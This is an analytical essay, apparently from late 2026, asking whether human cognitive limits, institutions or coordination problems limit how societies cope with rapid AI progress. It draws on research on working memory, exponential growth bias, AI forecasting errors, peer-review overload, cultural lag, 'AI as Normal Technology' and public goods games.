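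People can keep only a few items in mind at once, but an item can be large. The letters F, B and I are three items to a child and one to an American adult. Experts rely on this kind of grouping, so the limit matters most for new problems, where nobody has yet learned which items belong together. It is also a serious obstacle when many parts interact. A bill with 20 provisions has 190 pairs that might conflict, far more than anyone can keep in mind. Writing the pairs down and sharing them among colleagues gets around much of this limit, which applies to one person working unaided.

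The amount a person can learn in a lifetime is also limited. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. Because this limit stays fixed as human knowledge grows, each person can master a shrinking share of what is known.

In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), the economist Benjamin Jones studied Nobel Prize winners and famous inventors and found that the age at which they made their greatest contributions rose by about six years over the twentieth century. An ageing population could explain some of that rise, but Jones also found that these innovators had begun to produce major ideas about eight years later in life, and that they didn't make up for the late start by producing more after middle age. A career that ends at 65 is almost a fifth shorter if it starts at 31 instead of 23.

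Jones argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that researchers must learn what is already known before they can add to it. They respond by studying for longer, specialising more narrowly and working in bigger teams, and he found all three patterns among inventors.

This evidence is more useful to the argument for superintelligence than the 10-bit figure, because it shows a trend. It also applies to society as a whole, not just the individual, since a society whose experts start later and know narrower fields needs more of them to cover the same ground. But the length of training depends on more than the burden of knowledge. Universities decide how long a doctorate takes, and employers may ask for degrees that the work doesn't need. Jones also studied people who were trying to make discoveries. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a pesticide may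 need to know far less than its inventor did.

### Underestimating compound growth

People usually have a poor sense of where compound growth is heading, which makes their limits in speed and memory matter more. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria gave people series such as a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to extend it. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five years later the index would be roughly 22,000. In tasks like this, it was common for two-thirds of people to give an answer below a tenth of the correct one. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience of growing quantities improved their guesses.

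The bias has consequences outside the laboratory. Stango and Zinman found in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009) that households with more of it borrowed more and saved less. These households also gained more from financial advice, which suggests that outside help can make up for poor intuition.

A study from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic bears more directly on how societies cope than these findings about individuals do. In *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing* (2020), Lammers, Crusius and Gast tested Americans in late March 2020. People tended to think of the virus's growth as linear. When the researchers told some of them to avoid this mistake, their estimates of its growth rose, and so did their support for social distancing.

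That is a small example of better understanding leading to more agreement, and a defender of superintelligence needs such examples to be common. But the survey measured only stated support, and did so while the danger was new. The increase also took a few sentences of instruction. The instructions worked here but failed in 1975, so it is still unclear how easily people can correct the bias.

### A century of technology in ten years

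Technology may soon change much faster than it did in any of these studies. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can do the work of human researchers to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They base this on their estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year worldwide, while AI research effort, after matching the human total, would keep growing at least 25-fold a year if current trends continue.

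"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates faster change with a thought experiment in which the discoveries and events of 1925 to 2025 are packed into the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and the Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

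If Kennedy and his advisers also thought and talked ten times faster, however, they would make the same decisions after the same amount of discussion. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that speeding up everything equally would change nothing. Their argument therefore also depends on what they call "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up but human thought, conversation and learning do not, and many institutions keep to fixed timetables.

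In a second version of the thought experiment, technology advances at its historical pace, but people are awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day instead of the normal 16 hours and 40 minutes. They have a tenth of the usual time to notice each new development, argue about it and respond.

The missile crisis gives good reason to think that having less time to decide would matter. Robert F. Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in the negotiations and later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks." That is one participant's judgement about something that didn't happen, but he was well placed to make it. The example concerns a small group of leaders as well as the individuals in it, and they used the extra days to deliberate and to exchange messages. Sending those messages was so slow that the two governments set up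 a direct link in 1963. Better communications could therefore recover some of the lost time without anyone thinking faster.

The premise also combines delays caused by rules with delays caused by human cognitive limits, which need different remedies. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that the American drug regulator, the FDA, held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. They suggest that this may be partly because a rule requires the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If events moved ten times faster, as much would happen during a 15-day notice period as now happens in 150 days. But a legislature could quickly shorten the notice period, while human reading speed is much harder to change.

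How far human thinking could fall behind also depends on the technology. Many technologies can't affect people's lives until someone has run the clinical trial, built the factory and persuaded customers to buy the product. Where these steps take as long as ever, they slow a technology's spread and give everyone else time to adjust. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this, expecting faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or particle physics. Such delays protect people less against something like a new weapon, which can do great harm even if only one group adopts it.

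Their conclusion is awkward for advocates of superintelligence. Superintelligent advisers might help a great deal, they say, but the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions would still delay good decisions. They also argue that some challenges will arrive too early to leave to later AI. If people still make the decisions, they can take in better advice only as fast as they can read or listen.

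### Forecasts that were too slow

People already have trouble keeping up with AI. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts about AI with what had happened (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He reports that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, were among the worst. AI experts did better but also expected too little progress. Only the heads of AI companies tended to expect too much, and only by a little.

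Some forecasts were wrong by a wide margin. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, forecast that AI systems would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but it did so less than two years after the survey.

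Some forecasts have been accurate. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also finds a set of forecasts for 2025 mostly good. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Forecasts were about 13 points too low on a test of computer use and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. How slow people seem therefore depends on the forecasters, the subject and the time horizon.

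These errors could come from cognitive limits or from too little incentive to be accurate. Nobody loses money for a bad answer to a survey, and Todd admits that he rushed his own formal forecasts. If lack of care were the whole explanation, paying for accuracy should eliminate the errors. But an earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that participants in a forecasting tournament with cash rewards still underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. This counts against the incentives explanation, although the rewards may have been too small to justify much work. The company leaders did better, but they gain from raising expectations and see unreleased systems, and their record doesn't show which of these made the difference.

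Todd's account of his own mistakes offers the best clue. He had not appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. That is close to exponential growth bias, even though Todd follows AI for a living. His other mistake was a reasonable guess that turned out wrong. In early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast and slow trends. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he says his forecasts improved.

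Forecasters who can correct themselves within a year don't seem to have hit a hard limit of the human brain. Their missed forecasts also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because nearly all the questions depended on how fast AI would improve, and one wrong guess about that could make dozens of answers wrong. The errors still matter for society because governments and companies plan around expert opinion, and any that relied on the 2054 estimate would have been preparing for the wrong decade.

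### Papers without understanding and proofs without readers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because referees have to deal with what AI produces. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. These people would probably be unable to explain their results or answer questions at the conference.

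STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, received about 800 submissions in each of the two years before 2027. For 2027, its committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable guess, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665. Even if only one member reads each paper, that is about 17 papers for each of the 99 programme committee members, compared with 8 in earlier years for a committee of the same size. Submissions have also risen sharply at other conferences. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, went from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000 in two years.

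In peer review, the overload falls on a community rather than on one person, and expert attention has run short. An editorial note to Kretschmer's *On AI Disclosures* (2026) describes how AI makes papers easy to produce while refereeing them remains laborious. Incentives are also part of the cause, since an author gets the credit for a paper while other people do most of the work of checking it.

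Several of the new rules target those incentives. STOC limits each author to five papers and publishes every submission under its authors' names. Authors must also record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper because of a poor talk, without considering the paper's technical merits. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, and watching all of them would take at least 555 hours. They may use AI to help them if the authors consent. STOC calls the rules experiments and won't announce its decisions until February 2027, so nobody knows yet how well the rules work.

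A proof released in November 2026 is an exception to the STOC rules' assumption that someone has to understand a paper before others can rely on it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks, as they reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

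Human reading speed hardly delayed trust in the result on the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians have had much more trouble with long proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct. Hales and his colleagues settled the matter in 2014 with a computer-checked proof.

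The part of Lean that makes the final check on a proof is a fairly small program that follows fixed rules. It can be simpler than whatever found the proof, because checking that each step follows from earlier ones is much easier than discovering the steps. People can therefore rely on a proof that no one has read, without trusting the AI that produced it. They still have to make sure that the formal statement at the top matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is short enough for a person to read.

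The check gives confidence that the theorem is true, but people still have to study the proof to learn why it is true and what else the method might prove. A 76,000-line version of the proof appeared five days after the first and should make that study easier. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed this version by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading the 76,000 lines at the same speed would take under three days, though understanding them would take far longer.

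For most new technologies, nobody can yet write the formal statement that a computer would need to check. For example, nobody can formally state and prove "this pesticide is safe for bees", because the answer depends on field trials and on how farmers use the product. Computer checking comes closest to helping with software, where programmers can sometimes state exactly what a program must never do and prove that it never does. That could relieve some of the pressure on the open-source maintainers, but only for the properties that somebody has stated formally.

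## The view that institutions are the limit

Some critics of the argument for superintelligence think the pace at which societies cope with new technology depends on laws, organisations and state capacity (a government's ability to carry out what it decides), which already delay good ideas by years. Mathematicians could accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day because nobody stood to lose by it or had to vote on it, but most responses to a new technology need money, legal authority and the consent of people who may end up worse off.

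### The city water system

In January 2026 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama wrote in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* that a lack of cognitive ability is not the binding constraint on economic growth. One of his reasons is that people collectively have more of this ability today than ever before. That reason is weak, and much less convincing than his main example, because the need for thinking can grow faster than the supply.

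Fukuyama heard an engineer at a leading AI company suggest that advanced AI would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. He objects that people already know what a good city water system looks like, and that poor cities lack one because so many people have a reason to stop it. The first two columns of the table give his list of these opponents. The third is a guess at what a cleverer plan might offer each of them.

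| Who objects | Why | What a cleverer plan might offer |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | Higher bills | A cheap basic allowance, with higher prices for heavy use |
| Unionised water workers | Losing jobs to automation | Job cuts only as people retire |
| Business owners | Torn-up streets | Tunnelling, or digging one street at a time |
| The finance minister | Other priorities, and no way to raise taxes | A cheaper design, or a loan repaid from water bills |
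| Water mafias, who buy cheap water and resell it at extortionate prices | The shortage is their business, and they are armed | Very little, short of policing |

Fukuyama accepts that a superintelligent machine might understand all this, but says it would have "no way of overcoming" the problems. He then says that an implementation plan for the particular city is missing. These remarks don't fit together very well, since a greater intellect might be better than people at drawing up such a plan.

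Intelligence can do a lot about objections that can be met, but hardly anything about a party that profits from the problem and can't be bought off or overruled. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all five parties must consent and each independently has an 80 percent chance of doing so. The project then goes ahead with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33 percent. A plan good enough to raise every party's chance to 95 percent would lift this to 77 percent. Keeping the old plan and removing three of the five vetoes would lift it only to $0.8^2$, or 64 percent. But if the mafia has only a 5 percent chance of agreeing, the project goes ahead about 4 percent of the time, even with the better plan and the other four parties at 95 percent.

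If the city needs a hospital more than it needs new pipes, the finance minister is right to refuse to fund the pipes, and the limit in this case is money.

### From growth to coping

Fukuyama's essay is about growth, and much of it covers physical limits. Designers have to build things, watch them fail and try again, and he doubts that any amount of superintelligence could replace this with simulation. He thinks China, America and Europe would soon run out of farmland, water and energy if they grew by 10 percent a year. Such limits slow growth, but they also give people more time to cope with technological change.

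Political obstacles can help people cope with technological change as well as hinder them, since the residents and ministers who can hold up a water system can also hold up a dangerous factory. The obstacles do the most harm when a technology can spread without anyone's consent but the response to it can't. Software comes closest to this because, as Fukuyama points out, it spreads far more easily than physical goods. A new program can reach millions of people before a legislature schedules a hearing. For such technologies, his argument is probably stronger for coping than for growth.

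On this view, societies lack what *Cambrian Governance*, an essay on managing complexity, calls "institutional capacity", defined as the ability of a society's arrangements to deal with a given degree of difficulty or complexity. By this definition, better brains help a society cope only to the extent that they improve its arrangements or what people do within them.

### Cultural lag and the pacing problem

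The American sociologist William Ogburn named the tendency of institutions to trail behind technology "cultural lag" in *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature* (1922). He separated material culture, such as machines and buildings, from the adaptive culture of laws and customs that people adjust to it. Material culture usually changes first, and until laws and customs catch up, people live under rules made for older conditions. His main example was American factory accidents, which machines made far more common decades before the states introduced compensation for injured workers.

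Ogburn used "original nature" to mean what people are born with, which he thought had hardly changed since the last ice age. So he accepted the premise about the unchanging brain but didn't think it held invention back. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), which he wrote with Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. If several people reach the same result at about the same time, the earlier knowledge they all drew on probably matters more than any one person's exceptional mind.

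However, a lag is only a difference in speed, and slow thinking could cause it as easily as slow procedure. Ogburn gave several causes. Sometimes nobody has yet invented the law or custom that is needed, and sometimes one group needs the change while another has the power to make it. A defender of superintelligence could cite the first cause as support, and Fukuyama could cite the second.

Lawyers call the tendency of law and regulation to change more slowly than the technology they govern the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), the legal scholar Gary Marchant and colleagues divided the problem into two parts. First, legislators wrote many laws as if technology would not change. Second, legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adjust. To make a new rule, an American agency may have to publish a draft, answer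 comments, analyse costs and benefits, and then defend the rule in court.

American law on email is an example of both. A 1986 statute let investigators obtain, without a warrant, messages stored for more than 180 days. Storage was expensive then, and few people kept email that long. Thirty years later nearly everyone did, and the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant, but the Senate did not pass the bill. A federal appeals court had already ruled in 2010 that the Constitution required a warrant, which partly made up for Congress's delay.

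A lack of understanding is an unlikely explanation for this delay, since no House member voted against the change. But the problem with the email rule is easy to understand. When a technology is more obscure, officials may be slow because they can't tell what it does, and an outsider couldn't tell from the length of the delay whether the cause was the institution or a lack of understanding.

### Technical and social ingenuity

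The Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon takes a position between the two camps. In *The Ingenuity Gap* (2000), he uses "ingenuity" to mean ideas that people apply to practical problems. A society needs more ingenuity as its problems become more complex and urgent, and a gap opens if the supply doesn't rise as fast as the need.

Homer-Dixon distinguishes technical ingenuity, which produces things like pumps and vaccines, from social ingenuity, which produces and reforms institutions such as markets, courts and schools. Social ingenuity often has to come first, because people invent little without laboratories, secure property or someone to pay them. He also separates having an idea from putting it into practice. For example, designing fairer water charges takes social ingenuity, but the design does not help a city until somebody collects the charges.

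This partly supports the defenders of superintelligence. Designing an institution is intellectual work, and if good designs are scarce, a greater intellect could supply more of them. But Homer-Dixon had argued in an earlier article, also called *The Ingenuity Gap* (1995), that shortages can set interest groups against one another and lead them to block reform. Ingenuity then becomes harder to supply as the need for it rises. If he is right, a society in trouble may have many good proposals but be less able to use them than it was before the trouble began.

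His account is hard to test, because there is no unit for measuring ingenuity and one can always say after a society fails that it needed more ingenuity than it had. The distinction between having ideas and delivering them is still useful, because a shortage of ideas and a failure to deliver them need different remedies.

### Adoption at the speed of organisations

The fullest recent statement of the institutional view is *AI as Normal Technology*, which two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society, but over decades.

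Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products from it, people decide to use the products, and use then spreads through the economy as firms, habits and laws change. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention does little to speed up the later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

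People who hold this view cite electricity as their main precedent. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station opened, the gains from electricity barely showed in productivity figures. Factory owners saved little by just switching to electric power. The gains came once they had rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers, which they had to learn to do by experiment.

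Their evidence on AI is similar. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The two had also studied about fifty uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, in fields such as criminal justice and insurance. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Caution is one reason. A tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the health software company Epic, looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

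In a section of the essay headed "Human ability is not constrained by biology", Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that modern people are much more powerful than their distant ancestors, even though their brains are nearly the same, because they have better knowledge and tools. They accept that people are slow, but think this seldom matters. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow tool for the part that needs speed, and people keep overall control.

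"AI as Normal Technology" argues that tools extend human abilities beyond their biological limits, which is a good answer to anyone who treats the 10-bit limit as decisive. The argument is less convincing on learning, where the burden of knowledge has grown despite better tools. The paper also predicts that AI will leave people far behind, as it does in chess, at few real-world intellectual tasks. Advanced mathematics increasingly looks like one of the exceptions. The paper doesn't expect AI to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters a great deal here, because an AI adviser that can't persuade people to act against their interests has to find a plan that serves those interests.

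If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption is slow, the outlook for coping is fairly good, because regulators will have years to watch and adjust. Their argument is again weakest for harms that don't depend on wide adoption, since an attacker can use a tool for finding software flaws without first reorganizing a workplace. The essay discusses misuse but leaves out military AI.

### What changed in 2026

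Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed some users. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they found this strange and asked how good people's evidence could be if a single product release changed their minds. By the same logic, the fast progress of 2026 doesn't refute their view, but fast adoption throughout the economy would.

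AI's effects have been slow to appear in company results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. These figures are roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, though executives may not notice small effects, and results from a period that began with much weaker models are weak evidence about the latest ones. In November, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (leevinsel, 2026) described the way people take up generative AI as boring.

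Narayanan (2026) has since qualified the claim, telling machine-learning researchers in Seoul in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't believe any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He also said that AI researchers and programmers had to adapt first. This fits his theory quite well, since they can use a new model without waiting for a hospital or a ministry to approve it.

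His critics mostly attack the comparison with earlier technologies. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) reduces the dispute to whether AI can come to do everything people do, and do it better. theahura sees no reason why not, since companies can pay people to record themselves doing a task and train the next model on the recordings. If that also works for management, firms might no longer have to wait for their staff to learn new ways of working, and new firms run largely by AI could replace old ones that never adapt. Even a firm that can reorganise quickly, however, still needs planning permission for a building and a licence for a drug.

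Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs, but accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy. On the other side, a speaker on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* thought that armies, governments and companies would have significant difficulty putting a model into use, so having the best model on a laboratory's server would not be enough.

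### If AI speeds up AI

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close Narayanan's exception might be. They ask when progress in AI would keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in human researchers or computing power. In their model this happens when

$$\text{return to research} \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1$$

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. They put it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. The 6.5 is their estimate of how strongly better algorithms raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The unknown $\varepsilon$ is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on that index, and it must exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15 percent.

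Cunningham and colleagues tested this using a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. Models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the measured benefit was close to nothing. Since $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$, each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9 percent, below the threshold. The researchers consider the fourfold figure an overestimate, but they say the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

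Such an acceleration would be hard on institutions. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that the costs of a transition rise with its speed, and mention that some economists believe this happened when Chinese imports displaced American workers. They offer this as a conjecture and give no formula, but a simple one shows what is at stake. Suppose that each year's cost grows with the square of that year's change. If a society has to make a total change $D$ in $T$ years, at an even pace, the whole transition costs

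$$T \times \left(\frac{D}{T}\right)^2 = \frac{D^2}{T}$$

Making the same change in a tenth of the time then does ten times as much damage. If the damage per year grew only in proportion to speed, the total would be the same at any pace. So the conjecture matters only if damage per year rises more steeply than speed. That seems likely for workers, since a town can absorb a few redundancies a year through retirement but not the same number in one month.

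Cunningham and colleagues also expect regulators, democratic procedures and legal systems to lag behind. They add that rapid change may give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions. Older writers on lag mostly missed this danger.

Politics may also slow the acceleration itself. Residents don't need to understand the algorithms to oppose a data centre, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist.

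### Can smarter systems fix institutions?

The disagreement is clearer in a 2025 exchange on the forum LessWrong than in most of the formal literature. The exchange began with a post by the AI researcher Stephen Casper, *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*. Casper thinks researchers worry too much about alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their operators intend. He argues that alignment is enough for safety only if interactions among many systems cause no disaster and the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible.

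Casper draws a comparison with nuclear technology, which is almost perfectly "aligned" in the sense that reactors reliably make power and bombs reliably destroy cities, as their users intend. Yet people remain in danger of nuclear war for institutional reasons. Casper wants more effort put into government capacity, transparency and preparing for disasters, and he expects this work never to end.

One commenter replied that this made no sense, because everything about coordination and institutions would change if people got powerful AI and could control or align it. The commenter argued that most of today's institutional difficulties "can clearly be overcome by being smarter and more competent", and expected a critical period of a few decades at most. After that, much more capable successors would be running things and present-day people would have little influence over the outcome.

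Casper thought the real disagreement was about whether ordinary institutions would inevitably lose control to some small regime, which he considered unlikely. The commenter denied having meant that, and said institutions had already changed to suit the internet and widespread democracy and would change again. The commenter cared whether institutions made good decisions and saw no value in preserving the present ones for their own sake.

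The commenter is right that institutions aren't fixed, and a superintelligence wouldn't face exactly the government departments of 2026. But the reply has the same gap as Good's hope for a docile machine, because people have to bring the AI under control with the institutions they have now. They also have to get through the commenter's critical decades. Even if greater intelligence eventually solves most institutional problems, those problems could still be the binding constraint during the years that determine whether it gets the chance to solve them.

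Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, objected to Casper on other grounds. He thinks a safe outcome needs both technical solutions and institutions that apply them. His example was that inventing better precautions for studying dangerous viruses was worthwhile, even though some laboratories still use inadequate ones. Casper agreed that alignment solutions should exist and said his complaint was about how much attention they get. They still disagree about whether current methods are good enough. Casper thinks they more likely are than not, while Byrnes expects future AI to be much harder to align.

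Someone who thinks institutions will remain the limit has to assume that most of the missing responses are already known, as with the water system, and that the people blocking them would keep doing so however good the proposal. They also have to assume that AI remains an adviser, like Fukuyama's machine, which can't overcome the mafias because it can't command the police.

Anyone who thinks greater intelligence will fix institutions must assume either that most opponents would accept a better deal if somebody found one, or that the AI will have enough power to proceed without them. The commenter insisted that smarter systems could fix institutions in "high-integrity ways", which suggests the first assumption. The union and the shopkeepers might plausibly accept a better deal, but people who lose under any fair solution would have to be forced or paid to go along. Somebody would then have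 to decide to use force or payment, which is the decision institutions were supposed to make.

### Are bad institutions a product of limited minds?

A defender of superintelligence can argue that institutional limits are themselves cognitive limits. People design institutions, so if the designs are bad, perhaps the designers weren't clever enough. The social scientist Herbert Simon went further in *Models of Man* (1957), arguing that organisations are useful only because no individual has enough knowledge, foresight, skill and time. Many slow procedures do seem to be designed around the limits of the human brain. For example, an agency gives weeks of notice because people need time to read a proposal and write a reply, and it could safely give less if readers were faster.

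Other features of institutions are slow or clumsy because somebody wanted them to be. In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), the political scientist Terry Moe argued that American agencies are not designed to be effective. Groups that lose the fight over creating an agency often have enough votes to demand a say in its structure, and they use that say to impose procedures that hamper it. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson similarly argue that rulers of poor countries mostly choose bad policies on purpose, to stay in power, rather than out of ignorance. A cleverer adviser would help such a ruler use those policies to hold power more efficiently.

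The price test is a rough way to tell the two kinds apart. If an institution is bad by mistake, nobody should be willing to pay much to keep it that way. When companies spend heavily on lobbying to keep a rule that almost every outside expert calls foolish, the rule probably isn't a mistake from the companies' point of view. The test can mislead, since people also pay to defend things they wrongly believe are good for them.

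The speed of some responses also suggests that institutions are the limit. Automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden crash in American share prices in May 2010. Within about five weeks, regulators approved new circuit breakers, which pause trading in a share whose price moves too far too fast. American officials working on email law are of much the same intelligence but have moved more slowly. The regulators could act quickly because they had authority over the exchanges, the exchanges wanted to avoid another crash, and no second chamber had to agree.

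Some gaps in knowledge about institutions may also take a long time to fill, even with greater intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what an organisation knows is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down, and that learning more about societies often requires experiments on people. A superintelligence might learn more from each experiment and so need fewer of them. But it would still have to wait for some people to grow old before it could find out whether a new pension rule changes how people save for old age.

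## The view that coordination is the limit, and whether intelligence helps

A government can sometimes pay or force opponents of a water system to accept it. No government has that power over countries, so even well-run countries can fail to act together. Some critics of the case for superintelligence think coordination problems are the main obstacle and doubt that greater intelligence would solve them.

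An example with invented numbers shows why coordination might be the limit. Ten countries each decide whether to pay 10 into a fund against a shared danger, such as a new disease. The fund triples the value of the payments, and all ten countries share the benefit equally, including any that didn't pay. If all ten pay, each gets back 30 and nets 20. If one refuses, the other nine payments produce 270, or 27 per country, so the refuser nets 27 and the payers net 17. If nobody pays, everyone nets 0.

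Each payment of 10 returns only 3 to the country that makes it, so refusing saves 7 whatever the others do. Perfect reasoning doesn't remove this temptation and may even make it easier to spot. Economists call the situation a public goods game. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, give its general form:

$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{\alpha \sum_{j} c_j}{N}$$

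Here $\pi_i$ is what player $i$ ends up with, $e$ is the money each player starts with, $c_i$ is the player's contribution and $N$ is the number of players. The multiplier $\alpha$ is 3 in the example. The dilemma exists whenever $\alpha$ lies between 1 and $N$, because each unit contributed then returns more than one unit to the group but less than one to the giver.

A fine above 7 for refusing would make paying the better choice. Repetition can do the same. Suppose the countries face this choice again and again, with a chance $\delta$ of another round after each one, and everyone stops paying for good after any refusal. A country that keeps paying can expect $20 + 20\delta + 20\delta^2 + \dots$, which adds up to $20/(1-\delta)$. A country that refuses gets 27 once and nothing afterwards. Paying is therefore at least as good when

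$$\frac{20}{1-\delta} \ge 27, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \delta \ge \frac{7}{27} \approx 0.26$$

A one-in-four chance of meeting again looks easy to achieve, but the result also relies on a drastic threat. After one country refuses, the other nine could still net 17 each by carrying on as before. That gives them a good reason to forgive the refusal, which encourages any country that expects forgiveness to refuse.

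### Eight times as many brains

The world has about eight times as many people, and therefore brains, as it had in 1800. If people mainly lacked thinking power, one might expect them to have solved most of their serious problems by now. Sceptics about AI argue that the obstacles are instead the difficulty of working together even towards a shared goal, the need for food and land, conflicting interests, and some people's desire to dominate others.

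A single machine with the thinking power of a million people would avoid some coordination problems, since it could do their work without a million people having to agree. But companies and states would build such machines for conflicting purposes, and someone would then have to coordinate them.

This argument is shaky as history. People live more than twice as long on average as they did in 1800, and having more inventors probably helped. Adding people is also different from building a better mind, because each extra person has needs of their own and is one more party to satisfy. The argument is more convincing as a warning to compare a superintelligence with the systems that coordinate many people. Nobody plans a city's whole bread supply, yet the city gets roughly what it needs each day because prices coordinate thousands of bakers and shops. A machine would have to improve on arrangements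 like that, which is much harder than outthinking one person.

The philosopher Tanya de Villiers-Botha applies a similar argument to superintelligence in *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a 2025 book chapter. Among other proposals, she criticizes speeding up AI development despite its energy use, in the hope that superintelligence will fix the climate. She argues that problems like climate change seem intractable partly because many parties who habitually follow their short-term interests would have to act differently. A solution would have to work, be morally acceptable to all, and be achievable in time with the resources available, and she thinks there may be no such solution. She allows that a machine might find a cheap and easy answer to climate change, but sees a significant chance that it won't.

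"Acceptable to all" seems too strict a standard. Hardly any law or treaty has met it, and in the example, if two countries stayed out, the fund would still leave the eight payers with a net 14 each. Her point that somebody has to persuade self-interested parties is harder to answer. She also argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so a machine superb at one kind of thinking may be no better than people at another. A system that can prove theorems might be poor at getting countries to trust each other.

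### How intelligence could ease a bargain

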